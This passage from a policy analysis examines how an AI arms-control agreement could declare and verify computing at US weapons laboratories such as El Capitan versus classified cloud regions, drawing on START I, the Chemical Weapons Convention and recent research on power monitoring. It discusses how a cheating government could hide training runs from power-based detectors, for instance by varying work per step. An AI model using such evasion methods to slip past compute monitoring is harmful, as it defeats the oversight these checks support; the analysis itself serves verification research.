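Exempt sites may pass knowledge, rather than weights, back to commercial development. Biddle found that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts provide for information to flow both ways. OpenAI's cleared engineers may also later return to commercial projects. The laboratories have such ties too. Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing how well o1 could reason. Most of this is probably harmless, and some of it makes models safer. But if an exempt site tried out training methods that the agreement forbade elsewhere, an engineer could remember the result and use it outside. Fencing off the chips wouldn't prevent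 this, so an agreement would need limits on research inside the exempt sites, or on which staff could move between them and commercial development.

### Why ownership is a poor dividing line

The convenient rule of exempting government-owned computers and inspecting company-owned ones would be hard to apply to NNSA's cloud for Restricted Data, which NNSA set up with Amazon. Amazon appears to own the servers, while NNSA owns the data and at least part of the network.

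If the agreement exempted only government-owned computers, engineers could work on a weapon component at Los Alamos free from inspection, but the same files would be open to monitoring once they were in Amazon's cloud. NNSA would be unlikely to accept this. It could move the work back to its own machines, or buy the servers from Amazon and pay the company to keep running them. The purchase would make the servers exempt, even though the chips, building and staff stayed the same. Amazon could sell racks in any other classified region on the same terms.

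An exemption based on who owns the data would also fail, because it would cover every chip Amazon assigned to NNSA's work, and Amazon could assign more chips without moving them. If NNSA finished with the chips, Amazon might return them to other customers, and the other parties to the agreement would need a way to know when the exemption had ended.

The cloud also combines the weaknesses of the two kinds of site. It holds nuclear weapons data, so inspecting it is as sensitive as inspecting Livermore. A commercial company supplies its chips and can add more at any time. Its network has to reach laboratories and factories across the country, so it has more links to control than a single supercomputer. If NNSA rents a language model there, another company's weights will be inside a site that Amazon and NNSA already share.

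Scher and Thiergart's advice on bringing chips together points to location as a better dividing line. They argue that verification depends mainly on where the chips are, not on who owns or uses them. Scher and colleagues' draft applies the same principle to large commercial data centres, which could remain privately owned as long as the parties monitored them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

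For NNSA's cloud, the exemption would then cover specific racks in specific halls, and would list each chip's serial number and the permitted links. If Amazon sold the racks to NNSA or the two signed a new contract, the exemption would still cover the same hardware. Ownership would still affect who could admit an inspector and who paid for the delay. The United States would be responsible for Amazon's conduct even if Amazon owned the racks, because the draft makes each party answerable for training by anyone within its jurisdiction.

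## Which is easier to declare?

A weapons laboratory's supercomputer is much easier to declare than a classified cloud region, because most of what its declaration would contain is already public. Amazon has published little more than a name and an opening year for a Top Secret region. Amazon almost certainly knows the missing details, so the main obstacle is permission to release them.

### What the register would contain

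The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days from its entry into force to submit a register of its covered chip clusters. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the AI chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the network links between them. Each party would then update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers.

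The register does not record what the chips do. Baker and colleagues would make organisations declare both the computing they own and how they use it, but they consider use far more sensitive, because declarations of use would include model weights, training data and code. This difference helps secret sites, because the United States could state how many chips El Capitan has without disclosing any weapons simulations.

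### El Capitan's entry

El Capitan's location is easy to declare because it is already public. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA Administrator Hruby dedicates LLNL’s new Emergency Operations Center* describes a $100 million project next to Building 453, the laboratory's main computing facility. The project raised the power supply from 45 to 85 megawatts. NNSA wanted to be able to install a second exascale machine without first turning off El Capitan, so outsiders also know roughly how much the site can grow.

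The chip type and the network are public too. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists AMD's MI300A chips and HPE's Slingshot-11 network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says each node has four network connections of 200 gigabits per second. Each connection is eight times as fast as the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft treats separate host machines as a single cluster.

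The quantity takes more work. The first TOP500 entry gives El Capitan 11,039,616 "cores" rather than a number of chips. But each MI300A has 24 conventional cores and 228 graphics units, which makes 252, and

11,039,616 / 252 = 43,808 chips

The division comes out exactly, so this is very probably the number of chips in that benchmark run. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) show 11,104 compute nodes with four chips each, or 44,416 chips, and 32 login nodes, where users prepare their jobs. Adding the login nodes' chips gives the familiar 44,544. Livermore's highest count is 46,080.

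These discrepancies are small for a machine of this size, but the gap between the lowest and highest counts is 2,272 chips, about 140 times the draft's threshold for a covered cluster. A formal register would therefore still be useful. It would need a date for the count and a rule on whether to include login nodes and spare cabinets.

Livermore does not appear to have published the chips' serial numbers. It presumably has them in its property records, and HPE would need them to replace faulty parts.

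As for transfers, the public had far more than 14 days' notice that the machine was coming. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019) announced the $600 million contract more than four years before the first compute nodes arrived. The laboratory expected delivery in late 2022, but LeGendre and Bertsch record deliveries from March to May 2024. Under the draft, the United States would have had to give notice of each of those shipments.

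Venado's entry would be almost as complete. Data Center Dynamics gives its building (the Nicholas C. Metropolis Center at Los Alamos), the number of each kind of superchip, and the network, which is also Slingshot-11. The machine's TOP500 listing gives its power draw during a benchmark as about 1.7 megawatts.

### A Top Secret region's entry

The same exercise is harder for Amazon's Top Secret-East region because few facts are public. The name suggests the eastern United States, but Amazon gives no address. It has not said which chips are there today, or how many, and its planned 1.3 gigawatts is a single total that also covers Secret and unclassified regions.

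Outsiders often cannot tell whether a missing detail is a trade secret or a state secret. Amazon has commercial reasons to withhold the chip count of any region. A government official could probably also classify the count for a Top Secret region, because Amazon runs that region for the government. This table's entries for the cloud region are therefore partly guesses about who would object to publication.

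| Register line | El Capitan | Top Secret-East |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Public, down to the building | Name public; address unpublished and possibly classified |
| Chip type | Public | Commercially confidential, possibly classified |
| Quantity | Public, but counts differ by about 5% | Commercially confidential, possibly classified |
| Serial numbers | Unpublished; in the laboratory's records | Commercially confidential; in Amazon's records |
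| Links between chips | Public | Commercially confidential |
| Links to other secret sites | Mostly unpublished, probably classified in part | Probably classified |
| Transfers | Large purchases public years ahead; repairs unpublished | Commercially confidential, possibly classified |
| Use (not in the draft's register) | General purpose public; details of weapons work classified | General purpose public; customers' work classified |

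### Why the laboratories publish so much

The laboratories publish partly because they want rivals to know what they have. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, called the power upgrade at Livermore "a visible sign to the rest of the world" of the agency's capability, and said this contributed to deterrence. A country that no longer tests its nuclear weapons has a reason to show that it can simulate them well.

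Suppliers also want the publicity. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, an Nvidia vice president praised Venado as the first American supercomputer to use the company's Grace Hopper chips.

Government-owned supercomputers are also easier to declare because NNSA has to justify its spending to Congress every year, and much of the justification is public. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) shows Livermore's funding under the programme that runs El Capitan falling from $297 million in 2025 to a requested $233 million for 2027. In another volume, the department lists $115 million to speed up nuclear security work through AI. Neither figure identifies specific chips, but a large new machine would be hard to hide in budgets like these. Intelligence agencies' budgets are mostly classified,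 so no comparable table shows the rent they pay for a Top Secret cloud region.

Moving a machine to a classified network does not seem to make its hardware secret. El Capitan moved to an air-gapped classified network in March 2025, but NNSA later disclosed that the machine had grown slightly. By June 2026, its entry had reached 11.34 million cores, or about 45,000 chips, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

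Cloud companies sometimes publish details of their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with Nvidia H100s, was seventh in the same ranking. Companies do this when it helps sell their services, but a Top Secret region has few possible customers, and they can get the details privately. Publishing its address could attract attackers, and publishing its capacity would help competitors estimate demand.

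The 90-day updates could be the most sensitive part for an intelligence agency. El Capitan's chip count hardly changes, so each update would reveal almost nothing. But if a Top Secret cloud region gained 20,000 chips between updates, a rival would learn that some agency had a large new use for AI, and roughly when it started.

### The cloud company's inventory

A cloud company may already have a better register of its hardware than any government could compile, which is the strongest reason to doubt the laboratories' advantage. The company has to know which machines customers are using, and for how long, to bill them, and its staff have to know which rack a failed chip is in to repair it. Amazon therefore probably has a nearly live list of the hardware in each region, including type, location and serial number. If the United States ordered a confidential declaration, Amazon might be able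 to produce the raw list in days.

Most of the 120 days would then be spent deciding what to release. The list for a Top Secret region is presumably held on air-gapped systems, so cleared staff would have to bring it out, and security officers would have to check that it did not identify customers or their projects. Amazon could make this easier by declaring all the chips in a building together, without breaking them down by agency.

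Smaller classified clouds could take longer to declare. If CoreWeave and Leidos install chips in secure rooms that belong to several agencies and contractors, there may be no single inventory to copy. The government would have to combine lists from different owners and check that each rack appeared exactly once.

The staged timetable that Scher and colleagues mention could also cause trouble for the clouds. In their example, parties would declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. El Capitan would fall into the second group and Venado into a later one, and neither declaration would surprise anyone. But a Top Secret region's existence and approximate size could leak even if the register stayed confidential, because the date of its declaration would indicate how large it was.

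Because the cloud company keeps an inventory, an agency that had agreed in principle to declare the company's regions could no longer plausibly object that counting the chips would take years. But the inventory does not make the regions easier to declare than El Capitan, since the laboratories can also compile an exact list. They have fewer machines and change them less often.

### Who would sign

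The parties to the draft agreement are countries, so the United States government would submit the register for both kinds of site. However, more organisations would have to agree on the entry for a cloud region first. Livermore's staff could compile El Capitan's entry, and NNSA, which owns the machine, could approve it. In a cloud region, Amazon knows the hardware, government officials decide what is secret, and several agencies may share the region without any of them knowing how much hardware it has in total.

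Baker and colleagues allow either a company or a government to be the party that must prove compliance. Amazon knows the hardware, which is a reason for it to sign the declaration, but it could not lawfully give classified information to a foreign body on its own authority. It would be more workable for Amazon to certify its list to the government, with penalties for false statements, and for the government to sign the declaration. Scher and colleagues give a precedent for binding companies in this way. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, and Commerce Department regulations ensured that American companies complied.

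A company's part in the declaration would also make it harder to assign blame if the declaration turned out to be false. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could expect a cloud provider or its host government to notice violations before foreign inspectors do, and could treat a failure to report them as a sign of complicity. For a classified region, secrecy law might stop Amazon from reporting to anyone except the United States government. Other parties would then have little choice but to hold the government responsible, even if the mistake was Amazon's.

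### START I's secret coordinates

A declaration does not have to be public. The best precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Before signing it, the two governments exchanged data on the number, locations and types of their missiles, launchers and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*.

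They put the geographic coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement kept from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that such information about American sites was normally unclassified and that the Soviet Union had asked for the secrecy. The US Senate received the full text, so legislators could still examine what the government had disclosed. In an AI agreement, the United States might be the one asking for secrecy, at least for the clouds.

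The Soviet negotiators also worried that precise coordinates could have military value, so the parties generally gave locations only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly one nautical mile. An earlier treaty had given some locations to the nearest second. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if two similar-looking facilities stood within a minute of each other, the other side could ask for clarification or better coordinates.

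Rounded coordinates might protect a small classified hall among a company's ordinary data centres. They would do little to protect a large one, because Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the American government declared a site of that size, it would mostly be confirming what a rival already suspected.

START I required much faster updates than the AI draft does. Under the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, a party had to report most changes in its data within five days, with the new location and, for mobile missiles, the unique identifier. A rule like that would be burdensome for a cloud region where staff may replace chips every day. But if a party built or demolished a structure at a declared site, it could wait until just before an inspection to provide a new diagram. An AI agreement could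 similarly require chip totals every 90 days and a new list of serial numbers whenever inspectors arrived.

The precedent is weaker in one respect, because the parties to START I hid the coordinates from the public but gave them to each other, and a rival is who an intelligence agency wants to hide its sites from. Baker and colleagues note that the two superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear bases even though each could have used the other's list to choose targets, which is good evidence that governments can accept such a risk. But a missile deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, whereas an agency that uses AI to analyse intercepted messages gains nothing from telling China how many chips it has. NNSA would probably agree to declare El Capitan long before the intelligence agencies agreed to declare a Top Secret cloud region.

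Baker and colleagues describe a technical alternative that START I's negotiators did not have. The parties could put their declarations into a small computing cluster whose security both sides had checked, and the cluster would output only a limited answer, such as whether a total was below a cap. This could keep the count for a cloud region secret. But the two sides have yet to build the equipment and learn to trust it, so it is unlikely to be ready for a first declaration.

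### Would the distinction work in China?

For years, Chinese state supercomputing centres kept their largest new machines out of TOP500, until June 2026, when a previously unlisted machine called LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place from El Capitan. No Chinese computer had led the list since 2017 (Fortune, 2026).

That one submission filled in much of a register. TOP500 lists LineShine's site, its Chinese-designed LX2 processors, its LingQi network and its power use of 42.2 megawatts. Each processor has 304 cores, so the total of 13,789,440 cores works out at

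13,789,440 / 304 = 45,360 processors

which is close to El Capitan's number of chips. But one disclosure does not make a habit. In November, TOP500 (2026) noted that nobody had reported any other big system from China. Submission is voluntary, and an American laboratory could stop too, but it would still leave a trail of contracts and budget requests.

LineShine is also an awkward case for a register of AI chips, because it has only conventional processors. The draft would probably still cover it, as it would any supercomputer. On a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, closer to what AI uses, LineShine reached 7.92 quintillion operations per second. At 990 trillion per H100, that is 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 500 times the draft's threshold. The proper figure would use theoretical peak speed instead of measured speed, and is probably higher. AMD publishes the peak speeds of El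 Capitan's chips, but the other parties might have to ask China for the LX2's peak speed or test the chip themselves.

The American distinction between government machines and company clouds is harder to apply to LineShine, in Shenzhen. The machine is in a national centre, but TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists its maker as Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co., Ltd. The ranking does not show whether the state owns that company, who owns the processors, whether businesses can rent time on them or whether any of the work is military. LineShine could therefore be the counterpart of an American civilian laboratory's supercomputer, a public cloud or a mix of the two.

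China also has large company-owned data centres, such as Alibaba's at Zhangbei, and the army or the security services could presumably rent space in one. If an agreement exempted "state-owned supercomputers", the United States would get an exemption for a handful of laboratory machines, while China might claim one for any data centre in which the state had a controlling share. An exemption for "weapons-laboratory machines" would be narrower, but while NNSA has publicly identified El Capitan as a nuclear weapons computer, nobody has done the same for a Chinese machine in the ranking's top ten.

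The register's entries would work in both countries, since a chip has a location, a type and a serial number whoever owns it. The categories of owner would not, so negotiators would do better to name individual sites. Even then, the bargain could look uneven, because the United States would reveal little by declaring El Capitan, whereas China might be revealing its weapons designers' computers for the first time. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for an equally new disclosure in return, most obviously of the Top Secret cloud regions.

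## Which is easier to verify?

The size of a weapons laboratory's supercomputer is easier to verify than that of a classified cloud region, but the supercomputer's use would be harder to verify. Inspectors could count El Capitan's cabinets in an hour or two, and the count would stay nearly correct for a year. They could not tell how much of the machine's time goes to AI, because the rest goes to weapons simulations that foreigners may not examine. A cloud hall where the chips only run finished models would be much simpler to check. Nobody yet has a method that would reliably catch a determined government misusing either kind of site.

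### Size and use

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, two for the computing that a party declares and two for what it might leave out:

- 1A: the party really did the work it describes.
- 1B: that work obeys the rules.
- 2A: the declared machines did no other large work.
- 2B: there are no undeclared machines, either inside known data centres or anywhere else.

Checking that an exempt site is no larger than declared is part of 2B, while checking what its chips do takes the other three. How much the other parties need to know depends on the exemption. If a site may train whatever it likes up to a fixed number of chips, they only have to check its size. If it is exempt only from inspection, they also need some evidence of how its chips are used.

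Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by the subgoal it covers worst, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit that one. If inspectors could confirm El Capitan's size but not its use, rivals would have to plan for the possibility that all of its 44,100 H100-equivalents were training a forbidden model.

The methods also have a lower limit. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and warn that smaller violations could fall within the margins of error. Venado, with about 2,600 H100-equivalents, is near that lower limit.

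### The view from outside

Satellite images can show that a building exists and is being enlarged. At Livermore they should show the electrical and cooling equipment from the computing centre's power upgrade, but they can't show whether a second machine now stands in the hall. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant, like that of the electrical equipment, is a rough guide to how much power the computers can draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

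These checks work less well for a cloud region. A classified hall on a commercial campus may look identical to its neighbours, and the heat and electricity readings may cover the whole campus. Amazon could turn an ordinary hall into a classified one without changing anything visible from space.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a government can build a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding large sites. They would forbid parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, as many arms control treaties have done.

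Sales records are more promising than satellites for finding hidden capacity. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can now train a model together. A laboratory buys one machine from one manufacturer, so its purchases are easy to follow. Inspectors could compare HPE's and AMD's delivery records with the number of chips in the hall.

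Amazon buys chips for all its regions together and designs its Trainium chips itself. Inspectors could learn from its orders how many chips the company received, but not how many its staff moved into air-gapped classified regions. To verify the number in those regions, they would have to account for Amazon's entire stock. Chinese inspectors would also depend on American companies to share their records for either kind of site.

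### Estimating chips from a power reading

A power meter offers a way to check a chip count without entering the hall. The sum is simple:

chips = metered power / power per chip

The power per chip has to include a share of the network, the pumps and everything else behind the meter. For El Capitan's 44,544 chips, the 30 megawatts of the benchmark run works out at 673 watts each, and the 36-megawatt peak in Livermore's own table at 808 watts. Suppose an inspector knows the type of chip, reads 30 megawatts and doesn't know which of those two figures applies. The answer is then between

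30,000,000 / 808 ≈ 37,100 chips

and

30,000,000 / 673 ≈ 44,600 chips

or about 41,000, give or take 9%. That sounds precise, but the gap between the two answers is 7,500 chips, nearly three times as many as Venado's Grace Hoppers.

Even this assumes that the machine is busy. Idle chips draw little power and switched-off chips draw none, so the reading can only show roughly how many chips were working. The electricity supply sets a rough upper limit on how many chips can run. The computing centre's 85 megawatts would run about 126,000 of El Capitan's chips at 673 watts each, almost three times as many as Livermore has. Someone who relied on electricity alone could therefore overlook a second El Capitan in the same building until it started work.

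The margin is wider for a cloud region because outsiders may not know which chips it contains. El Capitan uses about 680 watts per H100-equivalent, and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1,570 watts of capacity per H100-equivalent. A hall that drew 100 megawatts could contain 64,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio or 147,000 at El Capitan's. If Amazon declared the chip type and inspectors confirmed it on a sample of chips, most of that difference would disappear.

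Weapons simulations ruin any attempt to go from the amount of power to the purpose of the work. Ansari points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Suppose Livermore declared a month of nothing but weapons physics, and the meter showed a steady 30 megawatts. If training draws about as much power as simulation, half the machine could have been training a model all month:

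22,050 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 23 times the draft agreement's limit, and the total on the meter would be the same.

### Evidence from the machines

Verifiers with access to a site would have more methods available to them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that depend on devices and three that depend on people, and each could in principle be sufficient on its own.

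The first device layer is security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's data. These features would give the clearest view of a chip's work. But Baker and colleagues doubt that those in existing chips could withstand attacks by a government, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar ones.

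Livermore is unlikely to replace El Capitan's 44,544 chips for the sake of a treaty, so better security features would probably have to wait for the machine's successor. Cloud companies add new chips all the time, so they would get these features sooner. But Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, so a foreign government would have to trust a security feature made by the company under inspection. It would want to examine the design and take some chips apart.

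The next layer is network taps, devices vetted by both sides that record a sample of the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware beside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler approach of monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world.

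At a weapons laboratory, a tap between the chips would record fragments of weapons simulations. NNSA would have to trust that the device could never leak them, even though a rival had helped design it. A tap on a cloud region's outside link is easier to accept if it measures only the volume of traffic, which it could do even if the traffic were encrypted. A large flow would be suspicious in a data hall used only for inference, but at a laboratory, ordinary transfers of simulation files would cause repeated false alarms.

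In *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a way to verify how a site uses its AI chips without exposing secret work. A small trusted processor in a tamper-proof case would sit beside each chip and confirm particular facts about its use. They give the example of a laboratory that handles dangerous biological data and wants to prove that it isn't training powerful models on the data, without revealing its analysis. A weapons laboratory has the same problem. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still rated the idea as needing research.

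### What a power meter can't rule out

The last device layer is analog sensors, which measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions from outside the chip. The host can't falsify the readings through its own software, and technicians could add the sensors to existing machines. Much of the new research in 2026 concerns these sensors. It suggests that power readings are a poor measure of total computing but useful for detecting training.

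Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much extra computing a cheat could hide behind an honest-looking electricity bill. The trick is to run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on something else. In outline, the limit is

hidden operations = (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) / energy per hidden operation

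On an Nvidia A100 chip, a declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51. The chip's overhead power, which it draws without doing any declared work, could vary by 41.2 watts. Its peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity:

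0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 116% is a theoretical ceiling, and the trick that Kimpson and colleagues tested on a chip hid 41%.

Further checks and assumptions lower the ceiling. The table adds them one at a time and applies the same percentages to El Capitan. The El Capitan figures are only illustrative, because the measurements come from single chips made by a different manufacturer.

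| What the verifier has | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Same share of El Capitan, in H100-equivalents | What this would require at Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format | 116% | 51,000 | Confirming the number formats in weapons codes |
| Also re-runs the declared work | 34% | 15,000 | Copies of the codes and their inputs |
| Also assumes hidden work resembles two tested AI workloads | 7.1% | 3,100 | No further secrets |
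| Also assumes the chips stay warm | 5.9% | 2,600 | No further secrets |

Re-running the declared work brings the big improvement, but NNSA would never hand over a weapons code for that. Even elsewhere, re-running helps only if the verifier also knows how fast the chip's clock was running. No method ready for use can establish this, and without it the ceiling stays at about 100%. The last row still allows a lot of hidden work, equal to 2,600 H100s at full speed, which would reach 10²⁴ operations in four and a half days.

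The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the detector caught 96% or more of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

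The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which hid the beat in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs, and in a small test the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model. The results are encouraging, but the power traces came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real one.

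The detector suits a cloud region much better than a weapons laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues built it to distinguish training from running finished models, which is the distinction that matters in a cloud region. They also warn that non-AI programs with a cycle similar to training will trigger it. Many physics simulations have such a cycle because they advance in small steps and exchange data between nodes after each one. At Livermore, these simulations might trigger the detector all day, and staff could then hide a training run among them.

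A more sensitive probe might distinguish AI work from simulations. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The non-AI recordings were of 25 kinds, including the idle chip. The hardest disguise to detect was a light form of fine-tuning mixed with ordinary use of the model. The software detected it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule.

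The probe would still be difficult to use on El Capitan. It needs physical access to each chip it checks, and El Capitan's chips combine a conventional and a graphics processor, so their signals would mix. The greater obstacle is that such a probe can collect secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from the same kind of measurement. If a sensor can distinguish a weapons simulation from AI training, NNSA will worry about what else an expert could learn from the recording.

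### Work that isn't AI

Baker and colleagues discuss in an appendix how a verifier should handle non-AI work on AI chips. The host could move the work to other kinds of chip, or do the same task with a neural network so that the methods for checking AI apply. Otherwise, the verifier could re-run samples of the work, or confirm that it isn't AI by examining the code or how data move through the machine. If the work isn't sensitive, the host could show it to the inspectors.

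A cloud company could use the first of these for nearly everything if it kept agencies' ordinary software out of its AI halls. An inspector would then know that any non-AI pattern in such a hall was a violation.

Most of the verification options don't work at Livermore. The laboratory bought El Capitan to run simulations on those chips, and moving the simulations to conventional processors would waste the machine. Neural networks can replace some slow calculations, but scientists still need the original physics calculations to train and check the networks. The code and inputs are secret, so inspectors can't read or re-run them. Inspectors could instead monitor the movement of data between nodes or use a test on a computer that both sides trust, but neither method is ready for a machine like El Capitan.

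### Evidence from people

The other three layers depend on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee should make regular private visits to an office that the verifiers control, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also check parts of their employer's declaration against what they know.

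Staff reports would work well for checking the size of a laboratory's machine. People from all three laboratories use these computers, and anyone who submits large jobs has a good idea of how many nodes there are. Someone using a model in a cloud region sees only its answers and can't tell how many chips produced them. But the cloud company's purchasing staff, electricians and delivery workers know how much hardware went into the building. Many of them may never learn what it is for, so they could report extra chips without giving away an agency's work.

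Whistleblowers are less likely to reveal misuse at either site. Fine-tuning a model takes few people, and a government could choose them for their loyalty and tell nobody else. Staff with security clearances also risk prison if they talk to foreigners about secret work, so the agreement would need a domestic law protecting staff who make narrow reports to the verifiers. The law would have to specify what they may disclose, such as a false chip count, and what remains secret.

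Interviews rely on people revealing something unintentionally. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, which protects secrets but also lets a group prepare its answers. An inspector at Livermore could ask separate operators how many cabinets were running on a certain day and compare the replies, but could not ask what the cabinets were computing. In a cloud region, an inspector could ask a little more, such as whether anyone had used a hall for training, because the answer need not identify the customer.

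National intelligence is the only layer of verification that doesn't require the host's cooperation. The American nuclear laboratories have defended themselves against spies for eighty years, and they have relatively few suppliers and entrances. A cloud company has far more of both, so a rival could probably gather intelligence on it more easily. But a government can rarely publish its best intelligence without exposing the source, so China might be sure that an American site was cheating and still be unable to convince anyone else.

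### What inspectors could do now

Physical inspection is the most useful method that is ready now. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware and found that inspection could be deployed immediately, along with coarse power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. Those records also cover network traffic, but they don't cover government-owned supercomputers. Livermore's job scheduler keeps similar records, but these may themselves reveal weapons work.

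The technical methods that would replace trust are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters inside the chips, and another four years for enough chips to have them. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build special monitoring hardware. Researchers are also still working on ways to check specific declarations. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an H200.

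For now, Scher and Thiergart argue, inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. At El Capitan, they could count 87 or so cabinets, check that there were no hidden rooms and read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips were not on the register, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The same arithmetic works in a cloud hall, but the result goes out of date sooner. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, opens with the 1963 argument over a nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Three visits a year would be about four months apart. El Capitan might gain a cabinet in that time. A site growing as fast as New Carlisle recently did would gain more than 170,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would need to leave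 cameras, seals or meters behind.

### Restricted Data and foreign inspectors

The Atomic Energy Act makes a weapons laboratory legally harder to inspect than an ordinary classified site. The classification system rests largely on the president's own orders, so officials can share most secrets with a foreign government if the president approves. But the Act generally allows the government to share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation, such as the one Britain has had since 1958. Someone who discloses Restricted Data to help a foreign nation can go to prison for life.

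Congress made an exception to the bar in the 1990s, when it amended the Act to let the president authorise sharing Restricted Data where this is necessary to verify a treaty. Sharing still requires a formal agreement, and Congress seems very unlikely to accept one that let China see American warhead simulations. In practice, an AI agreement would have to work without giving inspectors any Restricted Data.

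Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to checking a supercomputer's size than to checking its use. Livermore already publishes the number of cabinets in a hall, which is not information about weapons design. Staff could stop classified work, turn off the screens and escort inspectors past closed cabinets, but they could not let the inspectors see which programs were running or on what data.

Most classified cloud regions would avoid the stricter law on Restricted Data, because they hold only ordinary classified information. An intelligence agency's work may be just as sensitive, but the president would have more freedom to decide how much of it to reveal. NNSA's cloud with Amazon is an exception, because the Restricted Data on its servers would bring them under the stricter law.

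### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting sites that hold many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military one. The host then negotiates managed access, under which it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It may also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

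Most of this would transfer easily to counting chips. A laboratory could cover its displays and labels, and inspectors could pick ten cabinets for staff to open. It would not work for checking how the chips are used, because the convention allows a host to cover up or switch off its computers. An inspector at a chemical plant can still test the air or a pipe when the computers are off, but in a data centre the evidence is inside them. The host would have to offer something else, such as sealed power recordings or a yes-or-no answer from a trusted device, and these methods still need research.

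No member of the convention is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, so governments have practised managed access of this kind mainly in exercises. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States would probably want a similar power in an AI agreement. If it had one, China would want one too, and either could refuse an inspection when it mattered most.

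### The American safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept these inspections, because it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States offered to accept them anyway, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that their nuclear industries would not be at a disadvantage. Its agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1980.

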